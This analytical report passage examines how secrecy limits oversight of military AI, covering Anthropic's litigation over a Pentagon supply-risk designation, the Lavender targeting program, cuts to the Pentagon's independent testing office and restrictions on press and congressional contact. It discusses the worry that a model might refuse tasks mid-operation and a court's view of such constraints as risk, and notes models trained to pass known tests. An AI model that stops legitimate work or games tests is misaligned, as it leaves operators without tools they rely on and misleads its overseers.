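Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the first designation. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company.

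Lin relied heavily on how officials had behaved. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government had also retreated from its main technical claim, that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

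The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the second designation. In April it refused to suspend it while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering in AI purchases during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

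That worry can be reconciled with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. Training can make a model refuse certain tasks, and it might refuse in the middle of an operation without anyone at the company acting. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before approving it, so they should be able to measure how often that happens. If they had published a figure, the public would have known whether the danger was serious. Without one, readers of the two opinions learn more about how much judges trust the defense secretary than about how Claude behaves.

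Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because the full court had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

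A win may come too late for Claude to regain its old position. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of the classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers.

The government has since made another public dispute like Anthropic's less likely. Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in national security bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without approval, a model that the armed forces depend on. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The first rule makes military sense, because troops should not lose a tool in mid-operation. The second gives suppliers a reason to keep quiet about uses that concern them. This matters because the Anthropic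 dispute has been one of the public's best sources of information about AI on classified networks.

### What the suppliers can see

Anthropic mostly did not know how the military used its models, though people often assume that AI companies do. It held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, but it could not read the Pentagon's prompts or see the risk scores that a monitor in Claude Gov gives them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the company's ban on surveillance and autonomous warfare as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over these two restrictions, but if the Pentagon had violated them, the company would probably have learned of it from the newspapers.

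In April 2026, before Google signed a deal for classified work, several hundred employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all such work. They argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge", and that refusal was the only way to be sure of avoiding them. Google signed anyway. It said publicly that it was proud to support national security and remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

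The employees had asked how Google would find out what the Pentagon did, but management's reply was about what the Pentagon should do. A supplier could negotiate a way to find out, and OpenAI says its classifiers will let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. But none of the documents on Google and xAI that The Intercept had received by September contained an oversight section like OpenAI's. The employees' remedy also has a drawback. If the most cautious company withdraws, the Pentagon will buy from others, and the staff most inclined to ask questions will no longer be close to the work.

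Microsoft's dealings with Israel suggest that the employees were right about how little a supplier can know about the use of its products. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers. That August *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft needed this report, which relied on leaks, to discover how the unit was using its product. It then investigated, found support for parts of the report, and cut off some of the unit's services in September.

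### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House national security lawyer, named this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The first box is official secrecy. Citizens cannot see most national security decisions, so they rely on people who can: government lawyers, inspectors general, members of the intelligence committees and sometimes judges. These people ask officials what they decided and why. The second box is the AI model. Modern models contain billions of numbers set by training, and even their developers usually can't explain why a particular input produced a particular answer.

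Deeks argues that secrecy and AI that is hard to explain make oversight harder in combination. Suppose a program marks a man as a probable militant. An inspector with a security clearance can ask the analyst for the reason, but the analyst may only be able to say that the program gave the man a high score. The inspector cannot tell whether the score rested on good evidence, a coincidence in his phone records or something that the law forbids officials to consider. On this view, AI makes it harder for anyone, including the cleared people whom the public has to trust because of secrecy, to establish that a decision was lawful and competent or to hold someone responsible for it.

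One objection to Deeks's argument is that human judgement is opaque too. An analyst who explains a decision may be making up a reason after the fact. Unlike an analyst's decision, a program can be rerun on the same input, and investigators can change one detail to see whether the score moves. They can also measure how often the program is wrong without understanding how it works, just as doctors rely on some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. The program's opacity is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears, provided that somebody keeps the logs and does the tests. But only people with access to the classified system can do that, and the public has to take their word for the result. Deeks's argument is therefore stronger about secrecy and opacity combined than about either alone.

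Deeks sees the opacity of AI models as a reason for more outside review, but judges have drawn a different conclusion from the same black-box metaphor. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and that Rao and Katsas suggested its unpredictability helped to justify the Pentagon's distrust. On this argument, courts should leave the risk to the defense secretary if nobody can say what a model will do. The same argument would apply to every model the Pentagon has bought to replace Claude, and accepting it for all of them would reduce outside review.

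### Exempt from the registers

Governments have begun to require civilian agencies to disclose where they use AI, but these rules mostly exempt the armed forces. Since 2020, American presidents have required federal agencies to publish yearly lists of their AI uses. The lists may show, for example, that a civilian department uses a program to sort benefit claims, and often whether officials think the program affects people's rights. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish them.

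In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum that prohibited certain uses of AI in national security and required agencies to keep internal inventories of high-impact uses. The list of prohibited uses was public, so citizens at least knew what the government had ruled out. The June 2026 directive dropped that list without replacing it, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the change. The directive also makes the chain of command accountable for AI and gives no role to an outside regulator.

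The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers exempted these systems because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and because they thought the international law of war was a better framework for weapons. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so if a company sells the same image-recognition model to an army and a hospital, the Act covers only the hospital's version. Constantin adds that a European laboratory that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, with no regulator to appeal to.

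A full public list of military AI would help an enemy work out where to attack or deceive it, so some exemption is reasonable, but a total exemption is harder to justify. A foreign army would learn nothing it doesn't already assume from an entry such as "a language model summarises intelligence reports for targeting staff, who must check each source", while a legislator could use it to ask whether the staff actually check the sources.

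Congress has asked for more information about weapons. Under a law passed in December 2024, the defense secretary must report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes its directive on such weapons, and Trump's memorandum now requires it to update that directive. The reports go to the defense committees, and the law does not guarantee that the public will see them. They also cover only weapons that meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous. That definition excludes a language model that proposes a building as a target for an officer to approve, even if the officer takes only a few seconds to decide.

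### Lavender

The best public description of how an army uses AI to choose targets came from a leak. On 3 April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a program called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

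The officers also described how colleagues used the scores. Before the army approved the program, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the program was right about 90% of the time. After that, some officers spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly confirming that the target was a man. For a junior militant, commanders allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Another program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and they often bombed him there.

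The 90% figure allows a rough calculation, if the sample was typical of the whole list:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked

The number of wrongful deaths can't be calculated from this, because the army did not strike everyone on the list and the leak did not show how many of those it struck were marked by mistake. But the seriousness of a 10% error rate depends on how the program is used and checked. That rate might be tolerable in a program that suggests whom to investigate. It is much more dangerous if the only human check is whether the target is a man, because most of the people wrongly marked were probably men, and nearly all the mistakes would pass.

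The Israeli military disputed the account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't determine which version is accurate. The six anonymous officers may have had grievances, or may have described practices that varied between units. But they agreed on specific numbers, and *The Guardian*, which had access to their accounts before publication, judged them credible enough to run the story the same day.

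The leak revealed an error rate, the time spent on review and the permitted harm to civilians, which critics without access almost never learn. It's hard to argue that these three facts gave Hamas a new capability. Knowing which behaviour raised a person's score would have been more useful to a militant, and the commander of Israel's main signals intelligence unit had already given examples in a 2021 book, such as changing phones every few months or belonging to a messaging group with a known militant. The figures that would have let outsiders judge the danger to civilians, however, came out only through the officers who spoke to Abraham.

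A leak is still a poor substitute for regular disclosure. Its timing depends on when somebody decides to take a risk, and this one came months after the strikes it described. Nobody could question the officers openly or ask for the sample behind the 90% figure, and readers have no way to learn whether the army later tightened the checks.

### The Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. His order gave the Pentagon six months to phase the model out, so using it in the war did not necessarily breach the order. In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command was using Claude in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification", as The Intercept recounts. The report established that the military used a language model somewhere in the process of choosing targets, but not whether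 the model suggested targets, ranked those that people had found or only summarised documents about them.

On the first day of the war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, by The Intercept's figure. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, and he said he did not know. That was probably true, since Anthropic had no access to the prompts. Without them, the only party outside the government with the expertise to recognise a fault in Claude had nothing to examine.

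In March the *New York Times*, citing people briefed on a military inquiry, reported preliminary findings that officers had set the coordinates using outdated data, from a time when the school building belonged to the Iranian base next door. This explains the mistake but doesn't show whether AI contributed to it. An analyst could have copied an old entry from a database without using a model, or a model could have carried the entry into a summary or a target list, where a busy reviewer would have been less likely to notice how old it was. Either way the military would need to keep the database current, but if a model was involved, it would also need to change how it uses the model. Investigators could tell which happened from the prompts, the model's answers and the log of who approved the target, all of which the military would hold.

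## What has happened to independent testing and its public reports?

Prompts and approval logs can show what went wrong in one strike, but finding out how often a system fails requires testing it under realistic conditions, preferably by people who neither built it nor want to buy it. In the Pentagon, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does this job. For decades it also published annual reports on its findings. The office lost most of its civilian posts in 2025, and in July 2026 it removed the links to those reports from its website.

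### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office, after a series of weapons had failed in combat or in tests. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cite two of these weapons in a letter released in August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The M16 rifle had jammed in Vietnam, leaving soldiers defenceless. The Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun aimed by radar and computer, performed badly, and at a demonstration in 1982 it reportedly swung its barrels towards the spectators. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1985, after spending about $1.8 billion.

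By law, the president appoints the director, a civilian, "without regard to political affiliation", according to Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The director and staff are also independent of the officials who buy weapons, as the excerpt on PolicyRisk shows. The armed services carry out most of the tests, but the office approves their plans and judges the results.

*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains how operational testing differs from other kinds. In developmental tests, engineers check prototypes against the contract, and the manufacturer may run the tests itself. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the finished product under realistic conditions, and the law bars the manufacturer from taking part. Live-fire tests, which Congress added in 1986, measure what a weapon does to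 its target or how well a vehicle survives a hit. The Pentagon usually can't buy more than a small first batch of a major weapon until the director of operational testing has reported to Congress. It can still go ahead if the report is bad, as it did with the F-35 fighter.

After these tests, the director has to give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results show that the weapon works. A weapon can therefore get a bad report either because it failed or because the services didn't test it enough to show whether it works.

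The office also sends Congress an annual report on all its work. If that report is classified or controlled, the law requires a second version that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". Under President Biden, the office had already tried to limit who could read the report. For fiscal 2021, it moved some findings from the public edition to a separate edition marked as controlled unclassified information. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the office gave up the effort after a public backlash. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told the magazine that recent reports had become too vague to show which weapons were good and which were bad.

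### What readers could learn about AI

At their best, the reports gave outsiders the kind of finding they almost never get about military AI. In the early 2010s, for example, readers could learn that a Navy laser for spotting sea mines from a helicopter flagged too many harmless objects. Crews could eliminate many of the false alarms by flying over the same water again, but this slowed the search. These findings did not reveal how an enemy could hide a mine. The software was simpler than today's AI, but anyone judging a target-recognition program would also want to know whether it raises too many false alarms, what operators do about them and what drawbacks that has.

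A more recent report covered the XM7, a new Army rifle with a computerised sight. POGO quotes the office's finding that the rifle and sight together had a "low probability of completing one 72-hour wartime mission" without a critical failure.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) covers several systems with some automation, including a carrier-based drone and the Army's new network for controlling air defences such as the Patriot. In the introduction, acting director Carroll Quade wrote that test ranges, rules and staff had to keep pace with autonomy and AI, which would take "significant and sustained investments". Quade also wrote that surveys are often the only way to measure how tiring or frustrating a system is to use. Such surveys matter for AI tools whose main safeguard is a human check, because a tired officer may approve whatever the program suggests.

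None of the report's ten entries on department-wide programmes is devoted to a language model or to Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding objects in drone video and satellite images. The office must cover programmes above a certain cost and may add others. The AI companies' 2025 prototype agreements were small compared with major weapons programmes. So even before July 2026, the annual reports covered weapons that contain some AI much better than they covered the AI tools on classified networks.

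### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require or that others already did. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The order also ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times. The office was back up to 45 posts in January 2026, according to the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*.

Hegseth's memo projected savings of more than $300 million a year, about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Pentagon later proposed for 2027. Warren and Norcross complain that by May 2026 the department had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

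Speed is a better argument for the cuts. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Pentagon would accept a higher risk of buying flawed equipment so that troops got it sooner. This makes some sense for AI, because a supplier may replace a model every few months, and the version tested can be out of use by the time a long test ends. Quade's report proposes combining tests that used to be separate, drawing on data from contractors and early users, and building diagnostics into the software.

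However, Congress kept manufacturers out of operational tests because they have a stake in the result. If the office relies more on their data, it probably needs more people to check that data. The office also probably wasn't causing much delay, since Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments had found no undue delay or expense from its testing.

The GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, examined the effects at the request of a Senate committee. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), released on 30 June, relies partly on interviews with action officers, the staff who follow particular weapons programmes. Some had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. When the contractor support ended, they had trouble getting test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database. They also lost secure workspace. Officers cannot read classified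 test results at an ordinary desk, so a shortage of secure rooms can delay a review even when the officer has the right clearance.

The officers warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning faults that nobody had recorded. Their warning calls for some caution because they were defending their own office, but the loss of staff and data is not in dispute. Military Times points out that the GAO described a risk, not a confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because unrecorded faults are hard for auditors to find.

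The cuts fell unevenly. The office set up new units for cyber and space and filled them faster than most others. It abolished two directorates, including one for policy and emerging technologies. The remaining areas listed by the GAO include air, naval, land, space and cyber, but not AI or autonomy. Specialists in those areas may still test AI as part of a weapon, though the list doesn't show how many of them know how to do so.

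### Two counts of the lost programmes

The office publishes a list of the programmes whose testing it oversees. The GAO counted every programme on the list and found that the total fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. POGO counted only the programmes marked for operational testing and found that the number fell from 251 in May 2025 to 152 at the end of July.

The two figures differ partly because a programme can stay on the list for live-fire testing alone. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* found several prominent programmes in that position. The XM7 was one of them, so the office dropped operational testing of a rifle it had just found unreliable. Live-fire tests can show what the bullet does, but not whether a tired squad can rely on the sight for three days.

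Neither figure measures how many programmes lost supervision because of the staff cuts. The GAO found that the office removed some programmes because testing was complete, some because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and some because it decided they no longer needed oversight. But the list had held between 237 and 266 programmes in each of the previous four years, so ordinary turnover probably doesn't explain a fall of 92 in one year.

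The list also omits most of the Pentagon's fast-track programmes, which use a route called the middle tier of acquisition. This route lets the services field new equipment without some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. Action officers worried that the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The GAO did not report that any service had done so, but the temptation is obvious when the main attraction of a new AI product is that it is ready now.

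### How the reports came down

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, all unclassified. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, summarising a Bloomberg story, says the new director, Amy Henninger, ordered the change. The reports moved to a restricted network that requires a Common Access Card, an identity card for military staff, officials and some contractors.

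The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". An official argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Security officers have long worried that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined, and AI makes it much easier to read thousands of pages and connect them. An analyst who asked a model to list every recurring radar fault since 2000 might well learn something useful.

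But removing the old reports could do little to keep them from serious adversaries, who had had years to copy them. On 17 August POGO found that many of the files still opened for anyone who knew the address, so the removal mainly inconvenienced people who did not know where to look. POGO also published its own collection. The argument is more relevant to future reports, but the office could meet much of the concern by leaving out particular details, and it has not explained why that would not be enough. An official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether the next report would be public.

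Critics say the removal is illegal. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes publication of the reports as a legal obligation, and POGO cites two laws. One is the requirement for an unclassified version, but it only obliges the Pentagon to send that version to Congress. The other requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. It makes an exception for information the secretary withholds in the interest of national security, which is probably the Pentagon's best defence. The exception is awkward to apply to reports the department had already cleared for publication, in some cases more than twenty years earlier. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

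Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August. As of early December, no one seems to have reported that he had restored them. The public had lost another source in July, when the Pentagon blocked a GAO report on the F-35 by declaring that it contained controlled unclassified information.

### Three of ten posts

The Pentagon has a separate group for AI, the Responsible AI Division, within its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Officials told the GAO that the division's task was to speed up the adoption of AI "by building trust via rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring". Unlike the operational test office, the division is therefore part of an organisation that promotes the technology it assesses.

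The division was short of people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes its workforce problems. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and officials thought it unlikely to fill the others while a reorganisation continued. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the workforce problems.

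The GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, asking each about one AI system. Four said none of the system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Four said their offices had not identified any operational risks, which could mean the systems were harmless or the offices had not looked carefully. Ten systems are too few to represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February and thought the true number was higher.

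Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports two replies that directly concern secrecy. The Marine Corps said the department's tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, and the Air Force said suppliers' models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If the Marine Corps's experience is typical, staff may have the fewest tools for checking AI on classified networks, which are also the hardest for outsiders to see.

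The department's January 2026 strategy also changed what "responsible" means. Like the "any lawful use" clause, it calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A model without a supplier's restrictions needs just as much testing, because it can still misidentify a truck.

### The unpublished framework for frontier models

The government also tests the commercial models that suppliers use to build military versions. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6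 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some of it secret. A company that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information. Those reasons don't justify withholding which kinds of danger the government tests for, who runs the tests, or what happens when a model does badly. Customers and legislators need this information to understand what government testing means.

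### Secret tests and missing tests

When the Pentagon publishes nothing about an AI system, outsiders cannot tell whether testers found a serious fault and classified it, found nothing wrong, or never tested the system.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the silence costs. Suppose that 30% of new AI systems have a serious fault, and that independent testers find 80% of these faults and publish what they find. If a published report on a system mentions no fault, a reader can work out the chance that it has one anyway:

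Faulty, but the testers missed it: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

Not faulty: 0.70

Chance of a fault: 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.70) ≈ 8%

Without a public report, the reader's estimate stays at 30%, whether the testers kept their findings secret or did no tests. For the troops the difference is large, because after a secret test, commanders who receive the results can restrict the system or have it repaired. If nobody tested it, commanders know no more than the public, and any fault will probably first appear in use.

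Silence can be a bad sign if officials withhold mainly bad news, but the office removed favourable and unfavourable findings together, so the removal reveals little about any particular weapon. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, therefore went too far when he told Responsible Statecraft that hiding the reports was "proof positive" that American weapons were garbage.

Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a test was kept secret or never took place. POGO knew that the XM7 had lost its operational testing because the office had published its oversight list. The list revealed no test results or weaknesses. In May 2026 the office was still posting a public edition, but by mid-August its publications page linked only to an edition that required an access card. Older copies remained online.

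## How do rules on speaking shape the debate?

A Pentagon engineer who remembers a fault described in one of the removed test reports may still need permission to discuss it, even though the report was unclassified. Prepublication review is supposed to check finished texts for secrets, but message control also covers unclassified facts. A 1988 shootdown shows how much can depend on who describes an automated weapon's mistake.

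### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. That day Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the plane had been outside the commercial air corridor, descending towards the ship at about 450 knots. He also said electronic signals had suggested it was an F-14 fighter.

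The ship's computers recorded its sensor data. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says the tapes showed an airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code throughout. The U.S. Department of Defense published the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with Crowe's comments as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). By this account, the plane was 3 or 4 miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide corridor and above 13,000 feet when the captain fired. Only its course towards the ship was correct among the details that had made it sound hostile.

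The mistakes came from the way people and machines worked together. An operator had pointed the device that reads identification signals at the airport, which Iran's air force also used. The device did not follow the airliner automatically, so it may have picked up a military aircraft instead. Crowe found the error about height the most puzzling, and the investigators could not explain it, but Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* now offers an explanation. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, the Sides, had each given the airliner a track number. Aegis kept the Sides's number and reassigned the Vincennes's, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, his crew correctly reported an aircraft descending at 450 knots. The speed and descent that Crowe announced publicly were therefore probably those of the American jet.

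Crowe's first statement was probably an honest mistake, and the government corrected it in less than seven weeks. It released a 53-page unclassified version of the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Atomic Energy Commission had taken almost a year to publish the size of Castle Bravo's danger zone.

But the correction shifted attention from the equipment to the crew. Parts of the findings had leaked before publication, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that sailors under pressure had misread accurate radar data. Crowe likewise wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he also recommended changing the displays so that a captain could see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending without looking back and forth between screens. Anyone who knew only the leaked version would have missed the finding that equipment can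 perform as designed and still mislead the people using it.

The published copy leaves out names and some intelligence about Iranian plans, which is easy to defend. The handling of the ship's position is harder to defend. President Reagan had told Congress that the Vincennes was in international waters. In 1992, after an investigation by *Newsweek* and ABC News, Crowe acknowledged that it had been in Iranian waters when it fired, though he denied a cover-up. Iran presumably knew where the ship had been, so the error mainly misled Americans.

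Other officers' doubts also took time to become public. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, judged the plane to be an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than his own. He first criticised the cruiser's conduct in print in 1989. David Evans, a retired Marine officer, reports in *USS VINCENNES CASE STUDY* Carlson's account of an earlier confrontation, in which Carlson's predecessor feared that the cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, would provoke an Iranian warship, and headquarters ordered the Vincennes to back off. Rogers's own book describes him as cautious. Whoever is right, a reporter who had heard these doubts in July 1988 would have had reason to question the first account.

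### Press passes

In September 2025 the Pentagon told reporters that information "must be approved for public release" by an official "even if it is unclassified". Reporters who rejected the rules could lose their passes, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pete Hegseth targets news outlets, leakers as defense secretary* (2025). A revised version in October let officials declare journalists a security risk for asking unauthorised staff to disclose classified information and, in some cases, unclassified information. The Pentagon said the rules were meant to protect the building and national security information.

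*US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists* (Singh, 2026) reports that only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign. The others handed in their passes. Fox News and Newsmax, which usually favour the administration, were among those that refused, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's restrictive press access policy* (2026).

*The New York Times* sued in December. On 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman struck down the contested rules. He held that they were too vague and that officials had used them to exclude reporters whose views they disliked, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense*. One business day later the Pentagon issued an interim policy, described in the Clearinghouse's *New York Times v. Department of Defense*, that closed the reporters' workspace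 and required an escort for every journalist in the building. Under the policy, officials would also presume that a reporter who offered a source anonymity was deliberately inducing an unauthorised disclosure, unless the reporter could show otherwise.

Friedman ruled on 9 April that the interim policy violated his order. An appeals court temporarily let the escort rule stand but did not revive the rule on anonymity. The *Times* then challenged the escort rule in a second lawsuit, and on 30 June Friedman blocked the rule as retaliation for the paper's reporting. The appeals court restored it on 16 July, two to one. The majority wrote in *New York Times Company v. United States Department of Defense* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) that a rule applied equally to all reporters probably could not count as retaliation against one newspaper. Neither appeal seems to have produced a final ruling by mid-November,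 so reporters apparently still need escorts.

### Congress, conferences and lie detectors

On 15 October 2025, the day most reporters left the Pentagon, Hegseth and his deputy signed a memo requiring staff acting in an official capacity to get approval from the department's central legislative office before dealing with Congress or state elected officials. The armed services had previously managed their own contacts. The two officials said the aim was consistent messages in support of the department's priorities, and warned that unauthorised contacts could do damage "no matter how well-intentioned".

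Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clamps down on military interactions with Congress* lists the exceptions to the memo. The inspector general's office is exempt, the comptroller still deals with the committees that approve spending, and staff keep their legal rights as whistleblowers. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the review the memo ordered did not change "how or from whom Congress receives information". That is hard to reconcile with a memo that requires approval for every contact. A former senior official told CNN that the department has thousands of such contacts a month, so many may go ahead without individual approval. No one seems to have reported that the Pentagon has withdrawn the memo, or what its review found.

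A legal right to blow the whistle does not replace the ordinary conversations through which legislators can learn about safety problems. Senator Glenn learned about the unsafe SRAM-A warhead because he happened to visit Sandia and hear a briefing. The 2025 memo would not have applied there, because Sandia belongs to the Energy Department. But a Pentagon engineer who wanted to give a visiting senator a similar briefing on an AI system would first have to ask an office responsible for promoting the Pentagon's legislative goals.

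The limits on conferences are less clear. In July 2025 the Pentagon pulled its speakers out of the Aspen Security Forum, an annual meeting of officials and experts, and then suspended attendance at think tank events. Parnell said staff would vet invitations to avoid lending the department's name to events that conflicted with the administration's values. The suspension was either temporary or incomplete, because Hegseth spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum that December. The public does not know how strictly the Pentagon now vets invitations, especially those to junior technical staff.

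The Pentagon may never have adopted the broadest proposals for confidentiality agreements and polygraph (lie detector) tests. In March 2025 Hegseth's chief of staff opened a leak investigation and authorised polygraphs. A *Washington Post* article that the *Times* later filed in court reported that Hegseth's team had received an order to stop the tests. In October, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the *Post* reported a much wider plan. About 5,000 people in the secretary's office and the Joint Staff would sign agreements not to release "non-public information" without approval, and would face random polygraphs. Staff with clearances already sign an agreement that covers classified information, but this one would also cover routine unclassified memos. There seems to be no public evidence that the plan took effect, though staff who read about it may have become more careful anyway.

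### What is new since 2018

The Pentagon also restricted information in 2018, during President Trump's first term. The Federation of American Scientists described limits on interviews and visits to bases, newly classified details of missile defence tests, and the removal from a public report of troop numbers in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Officials reversed some of this within weeks, allowing publication of data they had blocked on how much of Afghanistan insurgents controlled.

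Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, told Congress he wanted more contact with the press, as long as officials gave their names. "I have yet to tell anyone they're not authorized to speak," he said. He objected to leaks about secrets, military movements and decisions the president had not yet made. The organisation replied that the department's conduct did not match his words.

Mattis's policy at least gave officials a way to speak openly. Under the 2025 rules, officials need approval to speak by name, and under the interim policy, reporters who promised to withhold an official's name risked losing their press passes. The newer rules also regulated what journalists could ask for, which the 2018 measures did not, and they put contact with Congress under a single office.

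### Corrections, sources and statistics

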